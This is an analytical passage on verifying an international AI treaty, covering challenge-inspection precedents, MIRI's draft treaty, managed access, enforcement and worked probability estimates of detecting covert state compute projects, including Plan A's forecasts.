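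Their draft would prohibit or control research on more efficient training of general-purpose models, on training across unmonitored sites, and on faster AI chips. Developers could use only approved methods in monitored training runs, so an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research. If these restrictions slowed the growth in training efficiency from a factor of 3 per year to 1.5, a tenfold fall in the computation needed to train a model of a given capability would take 5.7 years instead of 2.1.

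That is a substantial gain, but the restrictions would limit scientific freedom. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea. The ban would also become harder to verify if AI systems took over the research, because inspectors would have fewer people to monitor and interview.

Limits on publishing weights would cost less and might be easier to enforce, because publication happens in the open. A treaty could count publication as deployment and require a proof first. But anyone who downloaded the model could retrain it within a day, and the proof would not cover the new version. A strict treaty might therefore have to ban publication of the most capable models, even those with proofs. It would also need strong protection against theft of weights, and it could not recall weights that are already public.

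Another response is to tolerate small unverified systems and rely on larger verified ones for defense. This has some merit, because the amount of computing power also matters when running a model. If a hidden cluster runs 40 copies of a model to search for software flaws, a large data center could run many thousands of verified copies to find and fix those flaws first. Barnett notes that some dangerous abilities may appear only when a model runs for a long time on a large amount of hardware, which would favor sites that inspectors already monitor.

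Scher and colleagues reject defense as a general solution. Attackers may act before defenders have repaired every important system, and some attacks, such as releasing an engineered virus, may always be easier to carry out than to stop. Because one successful attack could be enough, having many more computers would not guarantee the defenders' safety.

Defense is also a less reliable answer under a verified-deployment treaty than under one that only limits training. If engineers cannot prove the most capable models safe, defenders will have to use weaker ones while a violator uses the best model it can copy. The defenders' extra computing power would then have to make up for their weaker models, and nobody has measured how much computing power that would take.

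## When may inspectors demand entry, and what may they see?

Satellite images, chip counts and informants can make a building look suspicious, but inspectors usually have to go inside to learn what it contains. Few governments would open a military base to foreigners on weak evidence, so a treaty has to settle in advance who may demand an inspection, how much evidence they need, and how quickly the state must let inspectors in.

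### Three existing rules

Under its older safeguards agreements, the IAEA may ask for a special inspection if a state's information and explanations are not enough for inspectors to do their job. The agency must consult the state first, and it needs the state's agreement to visit places not covered by routine inspections. If the state refuses, the IAEA's board can call on it to give access at once, without waiting for arbitration, and can report the state to the UN Security Council.

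Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have a much stronger right. *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* allows any of them to demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory. The accuser has to hand over the information behind its suspicion, but it doesn't need majority support. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the 41-member Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

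Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, a member can base a request for an inspection on the treaty's own network of seismic and other sensors, on national technical means such as its satellites, or on both. At least 30 of the 51 council members then have to approve the request. That number was a compromise with China, which wanted inspections to be harder to approve. Because seismic data locate an explosion only roughly, inspectors may search up to 1,000 square kilometers for as long as 130 days.

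| | IAEA special inspection | Chemical challenge inspection | Test-ban on-site inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can ask | The IAEA | Any member | Any member |
| Who decides | The state has to agree, though the IAEA's board can insist | Nobody has to approve, but three quarters of the council can stop it | 30 of 51 council members must approve within 96 hours |
| How fast | No fixed deadline | At least 12 hours' notice, then entry within 108 hours of the inspectors' arrival in the country | Inspectors arrive within six days of the request |
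| May the state refuse? | In practice yes, at the risk of a report to the Security Council | No | No |
| Times used | Two requests, one refused | Never | Never |

None of these treaties sets a minimum probability that a suspicion is correct. Drafters of an AI treaty would be wise not to set one either. In the earlier example, a building that looked suspicious in both images and electricity records still had less than a 10% chance of being the hidden site. A treaty that required strong evidence before an inspection would rule out most of the inspections it needed.

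### Why states hardly ever use these rights

Romania itself requested the first IAEA special inspection, in 1992, to expose secret plutonium work by the dictatorship it had overthrown. North Korea refused the second. The IAEA did not request one in Syria after 2008, although Syria repeatedly refused to let inspectors return to the site of the bombed reactor. Requesting a special inspection amounts to a public accusation, and another refusal would have shown again that the IAEA cannot force entry. Where the Additional Protocol applies, complementary access is a less dramatic alternative.

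No state has requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention in nearly three decades, even though the United States has accused several members of cheating. States may have held back because an accuser might have to reveal how it got its information, and an inspection that found nothing would appear to clear the suspect. The accused could also demand an inspection in return. Officials and analysts have long worried that challenge inspections will stop deterring cheating if no state ever requests one.

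On April 7, 2018, a chemical attack killed dozens of people in Douma, Syria. A week later, the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites that they linked to Syria's chemical weapons program. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have demanded an inspection instead, and questions their choice of the Barzah research center as a target. International inspectors had visited Barzah in November 2017 and seen no forbidden activity. That doesn't prove the site had no role in the program, but another visit could have tested the allegation before the bombing destroyed any evidence.

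No test-ban inspection has taken place because the treaty is not in force. The United States and China have signed it but not ratified it. The treaty's organization has rehearsed inspections, including large exercises in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014. An AI treaty that copied any of these rules would therefore adopt a procedure that has never exposed a hidden site against a state's will.

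### What the MIRI draft would allow

Scher and colleagues modeled the challenge inspections in their draft AI treaty on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but reversed the voting rule. Every member of the draft's Executive Council must approve an inspection, and the council starts with only two members, the United States and China. The article makes no exception for an accused member, so either country could veto an inspection of its own territory. The chemical weapons rule would suit a treaty between two rivals better, because neither could block the other's request.

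Once the council approves, the state has 24 hours to open the site. Officials from another member may search people and vehicles that leave in the meantime. These searches should keep the chips in place. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so an operator removing 10,000 H100s would have to get more than 160 metric tons of servers past the gate. But the operator would have time to erase its disks, and would have up to five more days if the accuser first used the draft's procedure for asking questions.

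The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. New START, which limited American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, allowed 18 a year, all at declared sites. It expired in February 2026 and nothing has replaced it, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). Twenty inspections a year would be more than enough to check ten false alarms, but checking the 300 in the pessimistic version of the earlier example would take 15 years.

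A country's own laws can also delay an inspection. If the owner of a private American site does not consent to a chemical challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal warrant, according to the US Department of Commerce's *CWC Clarification Procedures (Consultations and Challenge Inspections)* (2023). A judge would want evidence of probable cause, which an odd satellite image might not provide. A 1998 US law also lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the convention gives members no right to refuse. An AI treaty with a 24-hour deadline would need new legislation, and Congress might well add a similar exception.

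### Three inspections or seven?

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three visits a year, and the United States wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording, and the talks on a complete ban failed. The treaty they signed that summer did not ban underground tests, and the two countries later carried out more than a thousand of them.

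*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recommends that anyone designing limits on AI study this episode, because neither number was based on seismology. Each government was deciding how much doubt it could tolerate, and knew that inspectors could also be spies.

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 tremors a year looked suspicious, that ten of them were secret tests, and that inspectors chose which to visit at random. Three visits would have a 27% chance of catching at least one test, and seven would have a 53% chance. Seismologists could calculate these chances, but science could not settle whether 27% was enough to deter a country from cheating, or whether the higher chance justified four more visits by foreign officials.

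Opponents of a test ban also exploited real technical doubts. A state can muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but nobody knew how practical this would be. Daley, drawing on the work of the political scientist Nancy Gallagher, describes how opponents assumed it would be easy and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as fatal to the treaty. Supporters stressed how difficult it would be to dig the cavity unnoticed. Opponents of an AI treaty could argue the same way about underwater data centers or training spread across many small sites.

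### Access can also help an enemy

Inspections are hard to agree on partly because they can reveal too much. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this to explain why arms control is so rare. A state needs enough access to judge whether its rival is complying, but that access may also expose weaknesses in the rival that the state could exploit in a war. As Daley summarizes their account, the problem is worst when satellites are not enough and inspectors have to enter sites where both forbidden and permitted work take place.

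A simplified version can be written with two conditions. Let $a$ be the amount of access, $d(a)$ the chance that inspectors detect a violation, and $h(a)$ the harm to the inspected state from what they learn. An agreement is possible only if some level of access satisfies both

$$d(a) \ge d_{\min} \quad \text{and} \quad h(a) \le h_{\max}$$

where $d_{\min}$ is the lowest chance of detection that the rival will accept and $h_{\max}$ is the most harm that the inspected state will tolerate. If inspectors need to see half the rooms in a building to satisfy the first condition, and the owner cannot safely show them more than a quarter, there is no deal, even if both governments want one.

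Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, compare missiles with biotechnology. A missile silo is large, stays where it is and has no civilian use, so satellites can count silos without anyone going inside. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of legitimate trade secrets. Daley places AI data centers between the two. They are as conspicuous as a large factory, but one cluster may serve research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and the military.

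If China suspected an American air base of running an unproved model on 5,000 undeclared chips, its inspectors would want to count the chips, see how they are connected and find out what they are computing. In doing so, they could also learn how fast the United States can expand its military computing, which components it is short of, and where the power and cooling lines enter the building. A missile aimed at those lines could disable the site without hitting the chips. The United States would have revealed all this even if the base turned out to be complying with the treaty.

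This danger gives innocent governments a good reason to refuse entry, which makes a refusal harder to interpret. Suppose that a suspicious building has a 10% chance of hiding illegal chips, that a guilty government refuses entry 90% of the time, and that an innocent one refuses 20% of the time if the building is on a military base. After a refusal, the probability of guilt is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.2} \approx 33\%$$

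If the building were an ordinary warehouse, and innocent governments refused entry only 2% of the time, the probability that a government refusing entry was cheating would be 83%. These figures are invented, but they show why a government that planned to cheat would do better to hide its chips on a military base, where innocent governments refuse entry more often.

### Managed access

Managed access is meant to let inspectors check compliance without revealing anything else. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives an inspected state the right to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. An annex lists ways to do this, such as removing papers, covering equipment, logging off computers, and limiting laboratory tests to checking whether banned chemicals are present. If the state withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying.

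Some of these methods work poorly at a data center. At a chemical plant, switching off the computers protects secrets without hiding the chemicals, but at a data center inspectors need to examine the computers themselves. Covers could still conceal labels, screens and network connections while inspectors looked for AI chips.

The annex also lets inspectors choose a limited number of rooms at random. Suppose a state claims that a complex of 200 rooms contains no AI chips, but 20 of the rooms contain them. Inspectors who open 20 rooms at random have an 89% chance of finding at least one room with chips, and they leave 180 rooms unseen.

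A limited measurement can be even less intrusive. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which had an identical first stage. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from outside the missiles. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) argues that AI gives off no comparable signal, because nothing about a model's weights or code shows from outside whether it would escalate a conflict. That is true of a model's behavior, but inspectors at the air base could still use a power meter to confirm that its AI chips were switched off, while learning almost nothing about what the chips had been doing.

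Inspectors might not need to enter a site. *If you can't trust then verify* describes how American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, x-raying any container large enough to hold a banned missile. Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Inspectors at the gate of a military data center could check that trucks brought in no more chips than the state had declared. They would miss chips that arrived before the checks began and model weights sent in over a cable.

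Another option is to replace inspectors with instruments that both sides trust. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, points out that human inspectors remember what they see, but both sides can examine a program in full beforehand to confirm that it reports only the agreed result. The British government's AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined have demonstrated this on private data from several organizations. Because existing hardware may not protect state secrets from a great power, Harack suggests running the most sensitive checks in a neutral data center that both governments would guard.

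Instruments of this kind work best at declared sites, where inspectors can install them before the work begins. A newly discovered site would have no earlier records to check. People would have to go in first, so it matters who they are. A state may refuse to admit an observer from the accusing country to a chemical inspection, but the inspectors must record the refusal in their report. In the MIRI draft, both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors. The team might include engineers from Switzerland or Singapore, whom neither side suspects of working for the other. The two governments would have to agree on a list in advance, since an argument over names could easily outlast the 24-hour deadline.

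Scher and colleagues would also give inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites and rely more on automated monitoring there. They acknowledge that other members might find this unfair. A government could also abuse this arrangement, as it could an outright exemption for military systems, by classifying more of its data centers as military.

### Could inspections begin now?

Choussat and Khoja (2026), of the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety, think governments could manage without most of this technology. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, they propose Whole-Lab Inspection, in which American and Chinese auditors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. The auditors could walk around the offices and data centers, question staff, and read internal messages, code, experiment logs and records of chip use, but they could not change anything.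 AI systems would help them search this material, and they would look most closely at the jobs using the most computing power.

Such auditors would be useful for a verified-deployment rule because they could see engineers retraining or replacing an approved model, without having to identify the model from its power use or its answers. A company could still deceive them, but many employees would have to keep their stories and records consistent.

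The obvious objection to inspections is that they could leak secrets. Choussat and Khoja reply that AI companies are already so easy to spy on that auditors would add little risk. Employees change jobs and discuss breakthroughs on internal message boards, and a government can bribe staff or break into the network. They have a point, but a spy gets fragments and risks arrest, whereas an auditor would have a legal right to read everything. Their reply also covers only companies' research, so it gives the air force no reason to let Chinese officials into its data center.

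Their plan also depends on chip accounting to find projects outside the companies. They expect audits of the main suppliers to establish with confidence how many chips exist. That is too optimistic for chips sold before the treaty and chips China makes for itself. They compare their auditors to the inspectors who counted nuclear warheads in Russia and the United States, but those inspectors visited declared bases and were not looking for hidden ones.

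Daley doubts that more monitoring always makes an agreement easier. He considers a deal in which the United States and China would announce large training runs in advance. Even a narrow report on chip use could reveal how often a company runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing is, especially if AI systems combine it with satellite images and job advertisements. A rival could also store the data and analyze it years later with better AI.

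Daley expects this to create a vicious circle. Fear of spying leads a government to restrict access, and the restrictions leave more doubt about whether it is complying. Domestic opponents then use the doubt to demand stricter verification, which requires more access and revives the fear of spying. He says that filterability could slow this down. It means separating evidence of compliance from everything else, and letting the inspected side check what the inspectors collected and kept. He admits that we don't yet know whether anyone can do this reliably against a hostile state.

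Most of the disagreement depends on how much inspectors would learn that spies have not already found out. Inspectors may learn fairly little that is new at commercial AI companies, so Choussat and Khoja's auditors could plausibly start there. Daley's warning is more convincing for military sites, where inspectors would learn a great deal. A treaty could begin with the companies, but if it covered only them, governments could move forbidden work to military sites.

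Panda and James McKeon think negotiators should avoid planning for the worst case. The more damage a technology could do, the harder governments find it to ignore the worst possibilities, and American planners never stopped fearing a Soviet first strike. But uncertainty about a rival's abilities also does harm, and verification can reduce it. Since no treaty offers perfect detection, negotiators should compare imperfect inspections with having none. A treaty with an 80% chance of exposing a large hidden site would leave real doubt, but without a treaty, each government would have to guess about all of its rival's sites.

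This is good advice if a missed violation would do limited harm. It is weaker if one secret project could give a state a lasting advantage over everyone else, a possibility that Daley takes seriously. Governments that believed this would have reason to insist on a much better chance of detecting violations, which might never be attainable.

Panda also argues that politics has been a bigger obstacle to nuclear verification than technology. AI looks similar so far. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that the US–China dialogue and incident channel include no means of verification or enforcement. Daley proposes that experts from both sides start testing equipment together before their governments take fixed positions. An international group of seismologists did this for the test ban, but it took two decades, and he thinks AI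 would need much shorter rounds.

### False accusations and secret evidence

A government could accuse a rival just to see inside its data centers. The chemical convention discourages this with a review after each inspection. If the convention's council finds that the accuser abused its right to request inspections, it can consider making the accuser pay some of the cost. The test-ban council could go further and suspend that right. Having to pay would hardly deter a great power that wanted to see inside a military computing center, so a limit on the number of inspections probably offers better protection.

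Honest accusations often depend on intelligence that a government does not want to share. Agencies commonly share secrets on the condition that the recipient passes them to nobody else without permission. The MIRI draft would make this condition impossible to meet because everything the treaty organization receives goes to both Washington and Beijing, which could also endanger informants. American agencies would therefore have good reason to withhold their best evidence about Chinese sites.

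A workable rule might let the accuser show its evidence to a few trusted officials and give everyone else only the location. Any violation would then have to be shown by what inspectors found there. If they found 10,000 undeclared chips, nobody would need to know how the accuser learned of the site. But if the accused refused entry, other governments would have to decide, without seeing the evidence, whether to believe the accusation.

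### States outside the treaty

A treaty gives inspectors no rights in countries that have not joined it. Under the MIRI draft, the council could ask such a country for information, and members would be encouraged to watch it with their own satellites and spies. Members would normally refuse to sell it AI chips or the machines for making them, and could also stop it from renting chips in their data centers. Joining would be attractive mainly because members could keep making and buying chips.

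A state could also join and later leave. The draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must give up or destroy its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. A government leaving to build a forbidden system would be unlikely to comply, and North Korea's departure from the NPT shows how little a treaty alone can do about that.

### What happens after a confirmed breach?

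The response to a breach should depend on how serious it is. If a hospital runs an old version of an approved model, stricter monitoring may be enough, but a secret site with 50,000 chips calls for a stronger response. Daley suggests graduated penalties, such as extra inspections or the loss of access to the other side's markets. If the council in the MIRI draft finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, require the state to surrender chips, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions.

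Protective Actions include cyberattacks, seizing chips, and military strikes on data centers. Scher and colleagues intend them as a last resort, normally after sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council. An attacker would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop, and it could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. Other members would agree not to retaliate or treat such an attack as aggression. The draft cites the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the 1998 bombing of Iraq, and the June 2025 strikes on Iran as precedents. Scher and colleagues argue that states would consider force anyway, and that written conditions would make their behavior more predictable.

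The draft makes it easier to attack a site than to inspect one. An inspection needs the consent of every council member, but a single government can start a Protective Action if it has "credible evidence," and the council reviews the attack only afterward. A government that failed to win approval for an inspection could bomb the site instead. Requiring governments to offer an inspection before they attack, except in a real emergency, would remove much of this danger.

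The legal basis for such strikes is also doubtful. Article 51 of the UN Charter recognizes a right of self-defense if an armed attack occurs, and training or running an AI model is not an armed attack. Treaty members might agree among themselves to accept strikes, but a country outside the treaty would not have consented. The case for force would be weaker still under a verified-deployment rule, because many violations would involve systems that are unproved but not known to be dangerous.

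Force may also fail. Perry World House judges that American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities, and to coerce it into negotiating its program away, have not succeeded so far. An AI model would be harder to destroy than a centrifuge plant, because the state could keep a copy of the model's weights on a drive elsewhere. And if the United States and China were the treaty's main members, using force to enforce it would mean one nuclear power attacking another and trusting it to keep its promise not to retaliate.

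## Would a hidden project be found in time?

Finding a secret data center does little good unless other states have time to respond before the violator uses it to gain an advantage they cannot reverse. Nuclear inspectors have worked to numerical goals for timely detection since the 1970s, but nobody has set equivalent goals for AI.

### What would "in time" mean for AI?

The IAEA's goal specifies a time and an amount, called a significant quantity. *The IAEA's “Significant Quantity”*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, quotes the agency's definition, which is roughly the amount of material "for which the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded." For plutonium it is 8 kilograms, which allows for losses in processing.

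The IAEA defines detection time as the longest period that may pass between the diversion of that amount and its discovery. This should roughly match the time a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. The IAEA assumes that the state already has the secret plants it needs, has tested the process, and has made the rest of the bomb. It accepts longer detection times for states where it has drawn the broader conclusion.

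In practice, the IAEA's goals are looser than this principle. The agency estimates that a state could convert plutonium metal in 7 to 10 days, but it aims to detect a diversion within a month. FDD (2017), a Washington think tank, adds that the agency puts more weight on the amount of material than on the time to detection when judging whether it has met its goals.

For AI, the significant quantity could be an amount of computing, a capability, or a lead over rivals. Computing is the easiest to measure, since inspectors can count chips. But the computing needed for a dangerous model keeps falling, whereas physics fixes how much plutonium a bomb needs. A capability, such as finding and exploiting software flaws without human help, is closer to what other governments fear, but inspectors can't test a model they haven't found. A lead over rivals determines whether cheating is worthwhile. OpenAI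 counts both capability thresholds that change deterrence and the speed at which advantages erode among the features of AI most likely to affect international security. But a lead depends on everyone else's progress, so the same hidden project could be harmless one year and decisive a few years later.

A treaty would probably have to set its limit as a number of chips, use the other two measures to choose that number, and revise it often.

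A detection deadline is harder to set for a rule on deployment than for one on training. If inspectors assumed the worst about a state's preparation, as the IAEA does, they would assume it already had a finished model and a building full of chips. Copying the model onto the chips and starting it would take hours. No inspectorate could respond that fast, so inspectors would have to find the chips or the model before the state used them.

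### How long would a hidden project take?

A state that still has to train its model gives inspectors more time. With the same H100 speed and 40% utilization as in earlier examples, a training run of $C$ FLOP on $n$ chips takes

$$t = \frac{C}{0.4 \times 10^{15} \times n}$$

seconds. For $10^{26}$ FLOP on 100,000 chips, this is 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

| H100s | $10^{25}$ FLOP | $10^{26}$ FLOP | $10^{27}$ FLOP |
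|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 290 days | 7.9 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 7.9 years |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |

These times cover a single successful run. Developers also need computing power for experiments, so a real project would take longer unless the state copied a method that already worked.

The state also has to prepare a site. The first phase at Ulanqab took about 15 months, but converting an existing building can be much faster. xAI says it took 122 days in 2024 to install 100,000 Nvidia chips in a former factory in Memphis. A state that matched this and then trained for 29 days would finish in about five months. With 10,000 chips and the same preparation time, it would need more than 13 months.

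Inspectors can enter a site within days once they have permission, but building a case takes much longer. The IAEA requested a special inspection in North Korea about nine months after receiving the country's false declaration, and Western agencies investigated Fordow for several years. If investigators started when construction did and took nine months, they would interrupt the project with 10,000 chips, but the one with 100,000 chips would have finished four months earlier.

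Large projects finish training sooner, which seems to favor them, but a large site is also easier to notice. If the chance of discovery in any month were proportional to the number of chips, a project with ten times as many chips would run ten times the risk each month but train for a tenth as long, so its overall risk during training would be the same. A state would therefore do better with a small, slow project if the monthly chance of discovery falls faster than the number of chips. That is probably true around 10 MW, where satellite analysts start to have trouble telling data centers from ordinary buildings.

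### How does evidence combine?

Several weak sources can add up to a strong one. If independent sources have yearly detection chances $p_1, p_2, \dots$, the chance that at least one finds the project within $t$ years is

$$1 - \left[(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots\right]^t$$

Suppose that intelligence agencies have a 30% chance of finding a given project each year, chip accounts 20%, informants 20%, and satellite images with electricity records 10%. These numbers are invented. The chance that every source misses the project for a year is $0.7 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.9$, or about 40%, so the chance of detection is about 60%. Over two years it is 84%.

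The chance of finding a project before its training ends is more useful than the yearly figure. At the same rates, inspectors would have a 31% chance of finding the five-month project and a 64% chance of finding the slower one in time.

A search that finds nothing is also evidence. If other governments initially thought there was a 20% chance that a state had a covert project, then after a year without a finding they should lower it to

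$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.4}{0.2 \times 0.4 + 0.8} \approx 9\%$$

This is a reasonable way to decide how far to trust a state, but it assumes that the sources are independent, and they might all miss the same things. A state could put its own chips in a tunnel on a military base, staff the site with a few dozen trusted people, and evade all four sources. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a covert project is hidden this well and that no source would ever find it.

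| Years of searching | Chance of detection if sources are independent | Remaining suspicion if nothing is found | Chance of detection with a shared blind spot | Remaining suspicion if nothing is found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 9% | 42% | 13% |
| 2 | 84% | 4% | 59% | 9% |
| 5 | 99% | 0.3% | 69% | 7% |

Five years without a detection almost rule out a hidden project if the sources are independent. With the blind spot, the chance of detection can never exceed 70%, and the estimated probability that a hidden project exists never falls below about 7%. Searching for longer with the same methods barely helps, because any project still undiscovered is probably one that those methods can't find.

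### Are the six layers independent?

Baker and colleagues propose six "largely independent" layers of verification: security features built into AI chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They expect that any one layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, so a state would have to defeat all six.

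Layered verification is most convincing at declared data centers, where a state that extracted a chip's signing key would still have to get past the power meter on the chip's supply. Even there, taps and sensors both need small trusted computer clusters to analyze what they record, so a state that secretly tampered with those clusters could defeat both.

The layers overlap more at a hidden site. Taps and power meters are no use in a building that nobody has found. Features built into chips could help show that registered chips had gone missing, but not chips that a state made or hid before the register existed. The three remaining layers, whistleblower programs, interviews and foreign intelligence, rely mainly on people. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that whistleblower programs depend on the number and loyalty of accomplices, and that interviews depend on how well those accomplices can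 lie. A small, loyal team therefore weakens both, and it gives foreign intelligence agencies fewer people to recruit. In the example above, if such a team made both informants and intelligence agencies useless, the yearly chance of detection would fall from 60% to 28%.

Baker and colleagues regard satellite images and public records as less robust than the six layers and treat them only as supplements. But a weak source that fails for different reasons can add more than a stronger one that fails whenever the others do. For example, even loyal staff can't hide a delivery of electrical transformers from a satellite.

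The layers that rely on people could start soon because they need little new technology, while the other three still need substantial research. Baker and colleagues found a plausible way to address every problem they identified. That is a good reason to fund the research, but governments can't infer from it how likely they would be to catch a cheat.

### How far could a covert project get under Plan A?

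The most detailed public attempt to answer this question is *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters. It recommends a plan based on the chip tracking discussed earlier and on audits of each side's data centers. In its scenario, the plan delays superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) from 2030 to 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports that inspectors could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The supplement on covert projects, quoted in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*, estimates that China could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity (80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if it prepared competently for a year before the deal. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, about 0.5% of the expected total. The 98.5% figure would leave 1.5% of chips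 untraced, which is close to the pessimistic end of this range.

The estimated diversion is a share of the world's chips, not of China's, so it doesn't support Astral Codex Ten's claim that the United States could be confident of auditing at least 98.5% of China's chips. In Plan A, China has about 8% of the world's capacity before the deal, according to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. If all the hidden chips came out of that 8%, the median diversion would be about 6% of China's capacity, and the upper end of the range would be more than a sixth.

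The median share is plausible by today's numbers. Half a percent of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents in Epoch's count is 100,000, the most that Koopmanschap and Barten think a state might be able to hide. The 1.5 million estimate is much larger because the scenario's deal comes years later, when the world has far more chips.

Even if a state hides the chips, other states could still discover the project while it runs. A comment in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, apparently from a member of the Plan A team, puts the chance that a covert project reaches "TED-AI" undetected before 2040 at about 10%. TED-AI is AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. The team puts the broader risk that a covert project overtakes the deal, or is on course to, at about 20%.

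Both estimates depend on the project advancing slowly. Astral Codex Ten reports that the hidden 1.5% would take more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. The comment gives three reasons to expect difficulty: the project would struggle to stay hidden, it would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal, and monitoring would stop it from using the best permitted AI systems to do its research.

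Training would take up only part of the decade. Another commenter recalls that in *AI 2027*, the group's earlier scenario, the leading company used $4 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP to produce its most advanced system, with its chips running at 30% of their top speed. At the same percentage of top speed, 1.5 million H100-equivalents would need less than three years to do that much computation. Most of the delay must therefore come from the research needed to know what to train, so the estimate is sensitive to several assumptions about research.

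A hidden project is more likely to be found in time if it gains little from legal research. Plan A would make research public so that outsiders could judge its safety, but a covert project could read it too. The Plan A team estimates that covert projects could use about 38% of all progress in AI under full openness, compared with 7% under strict secrecy. To limit this, Plan A would slow improvements in algorithms and make AI more capable mainly by adding computing power, which a hidden project can't copy.

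Another assumption is that nobody finds a much more efficient way to build AI. A critic points out that 1.5 million H100-equivalents can perform about as many operations as 1.5 million human brains, if a brain performs $10^{15}$ per second. Someone who discovered how to learn as efficiently as a brain could do a great deal with a hidden cluster. Plan A's defenders reply that such leaps have been rare, and that they would worry more if far more effort went into looking for them. But Plan A would put billions of expert-level AI systems to work on making AI safe, and Astral Codex Ten hopes they will replace today's designs with more mathematical ones. That research could turn up a more efficient method by accident.

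The timing of the deal also matters. The supplement assumes that China starts diverting chips one year before the deal, but a government that expected a treaty could begin earlier. *Additional research for Plan A* also warns that covert projects would be much more worrying if the deal started after AI had begun to speed up its own development. By then, a country that cheated would have better models and better research assistants. The same post says members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. The 10% is best read as their judgment, informed by a model that nobody can test.

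### Is open breakdown the larger risk?

The comment that estimates a 10% chance of success for covert projects also estimates a 50% chance that the deal will dissolve or badly degrade by 2040. Astral Codex Ten cites as precedents the START treaties between Washington and Moscow, which lasted for decades before New START expired, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. If these estimates are right, the greatest danger is that a government openly stops complying, which inspectors need no special skill to detect.

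Forethought, a research organization, argues that Plan A would make such a breakdown more dangerous because it holds back software while the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power makes a runaway improvement of AI about five times faster. At that rate, a process that would have taken a year without the deal would take two weeks if it began in 2033, and less than a day in 2040.

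Inspectors at declared sites would then have to notice a violation within hours or days. Plan A tries to deter violations by making each side's data centers easy for the other to destroy. American data centers would be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, and their chips would stop working without regular encrypted messages from the other country. Forethought doubts that the threat would work. If the United States cheated, China would have to give up its own data centers to destroy the American ones, and might prefer to race. Even a few days of deliberation could be fatal. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling a dispute before such destruction begins, so an ambiguous reading from a network tap might lead to either no response or a catastrophe.

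Forethought would instead start by freezing the number of chips and letting software improve slowly. States would then have less computing power to race with if the treaty collapsed. But software leaks more easily than chips, so covert projects would gain more from legal research. To limit this, Forethought suggests better security and software that runs well only on large clusters or on the legal projects' own chips, but it isn't sure which plan is safer. A treaty may have to accept a higher risk of covert projects to reduce the risk of breakdown, or the reverse. The estimates of 10% and 50% are a reason to protect against breakdown first, but both come from the same small group, and a covert project could cause a breakdown if other states discovered it.

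### Could a treaty tolerate some hidden chips?

Inspectors may not need to account for every chip if the ones they miss are too few to matter. A researcher at MIRI guesses that the equivalent of 10,000 to 500,000 H100s would escape monitoring under MIRI's draft treaty, through chips hidden beforehand or gaming cards adapted for AI. The researcher expects that number to fall as chips wear out and monitoring continues.

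At 40% utilization, the low end of that range, 10,000 H100-equivalents, would take 290 days to perform $10^{26}$ FLOP, and the high end, 500,000, would take six days. Either could break the draft's limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP within three days. MIRI claims only that these chips would probably not be enough to build superintelligence, because the treaty would also restrict research. In what the MIRI researcher calls a gut estimate, progress in algorithms might fall to a third of its current rate if the 500 most important researchers stopped.

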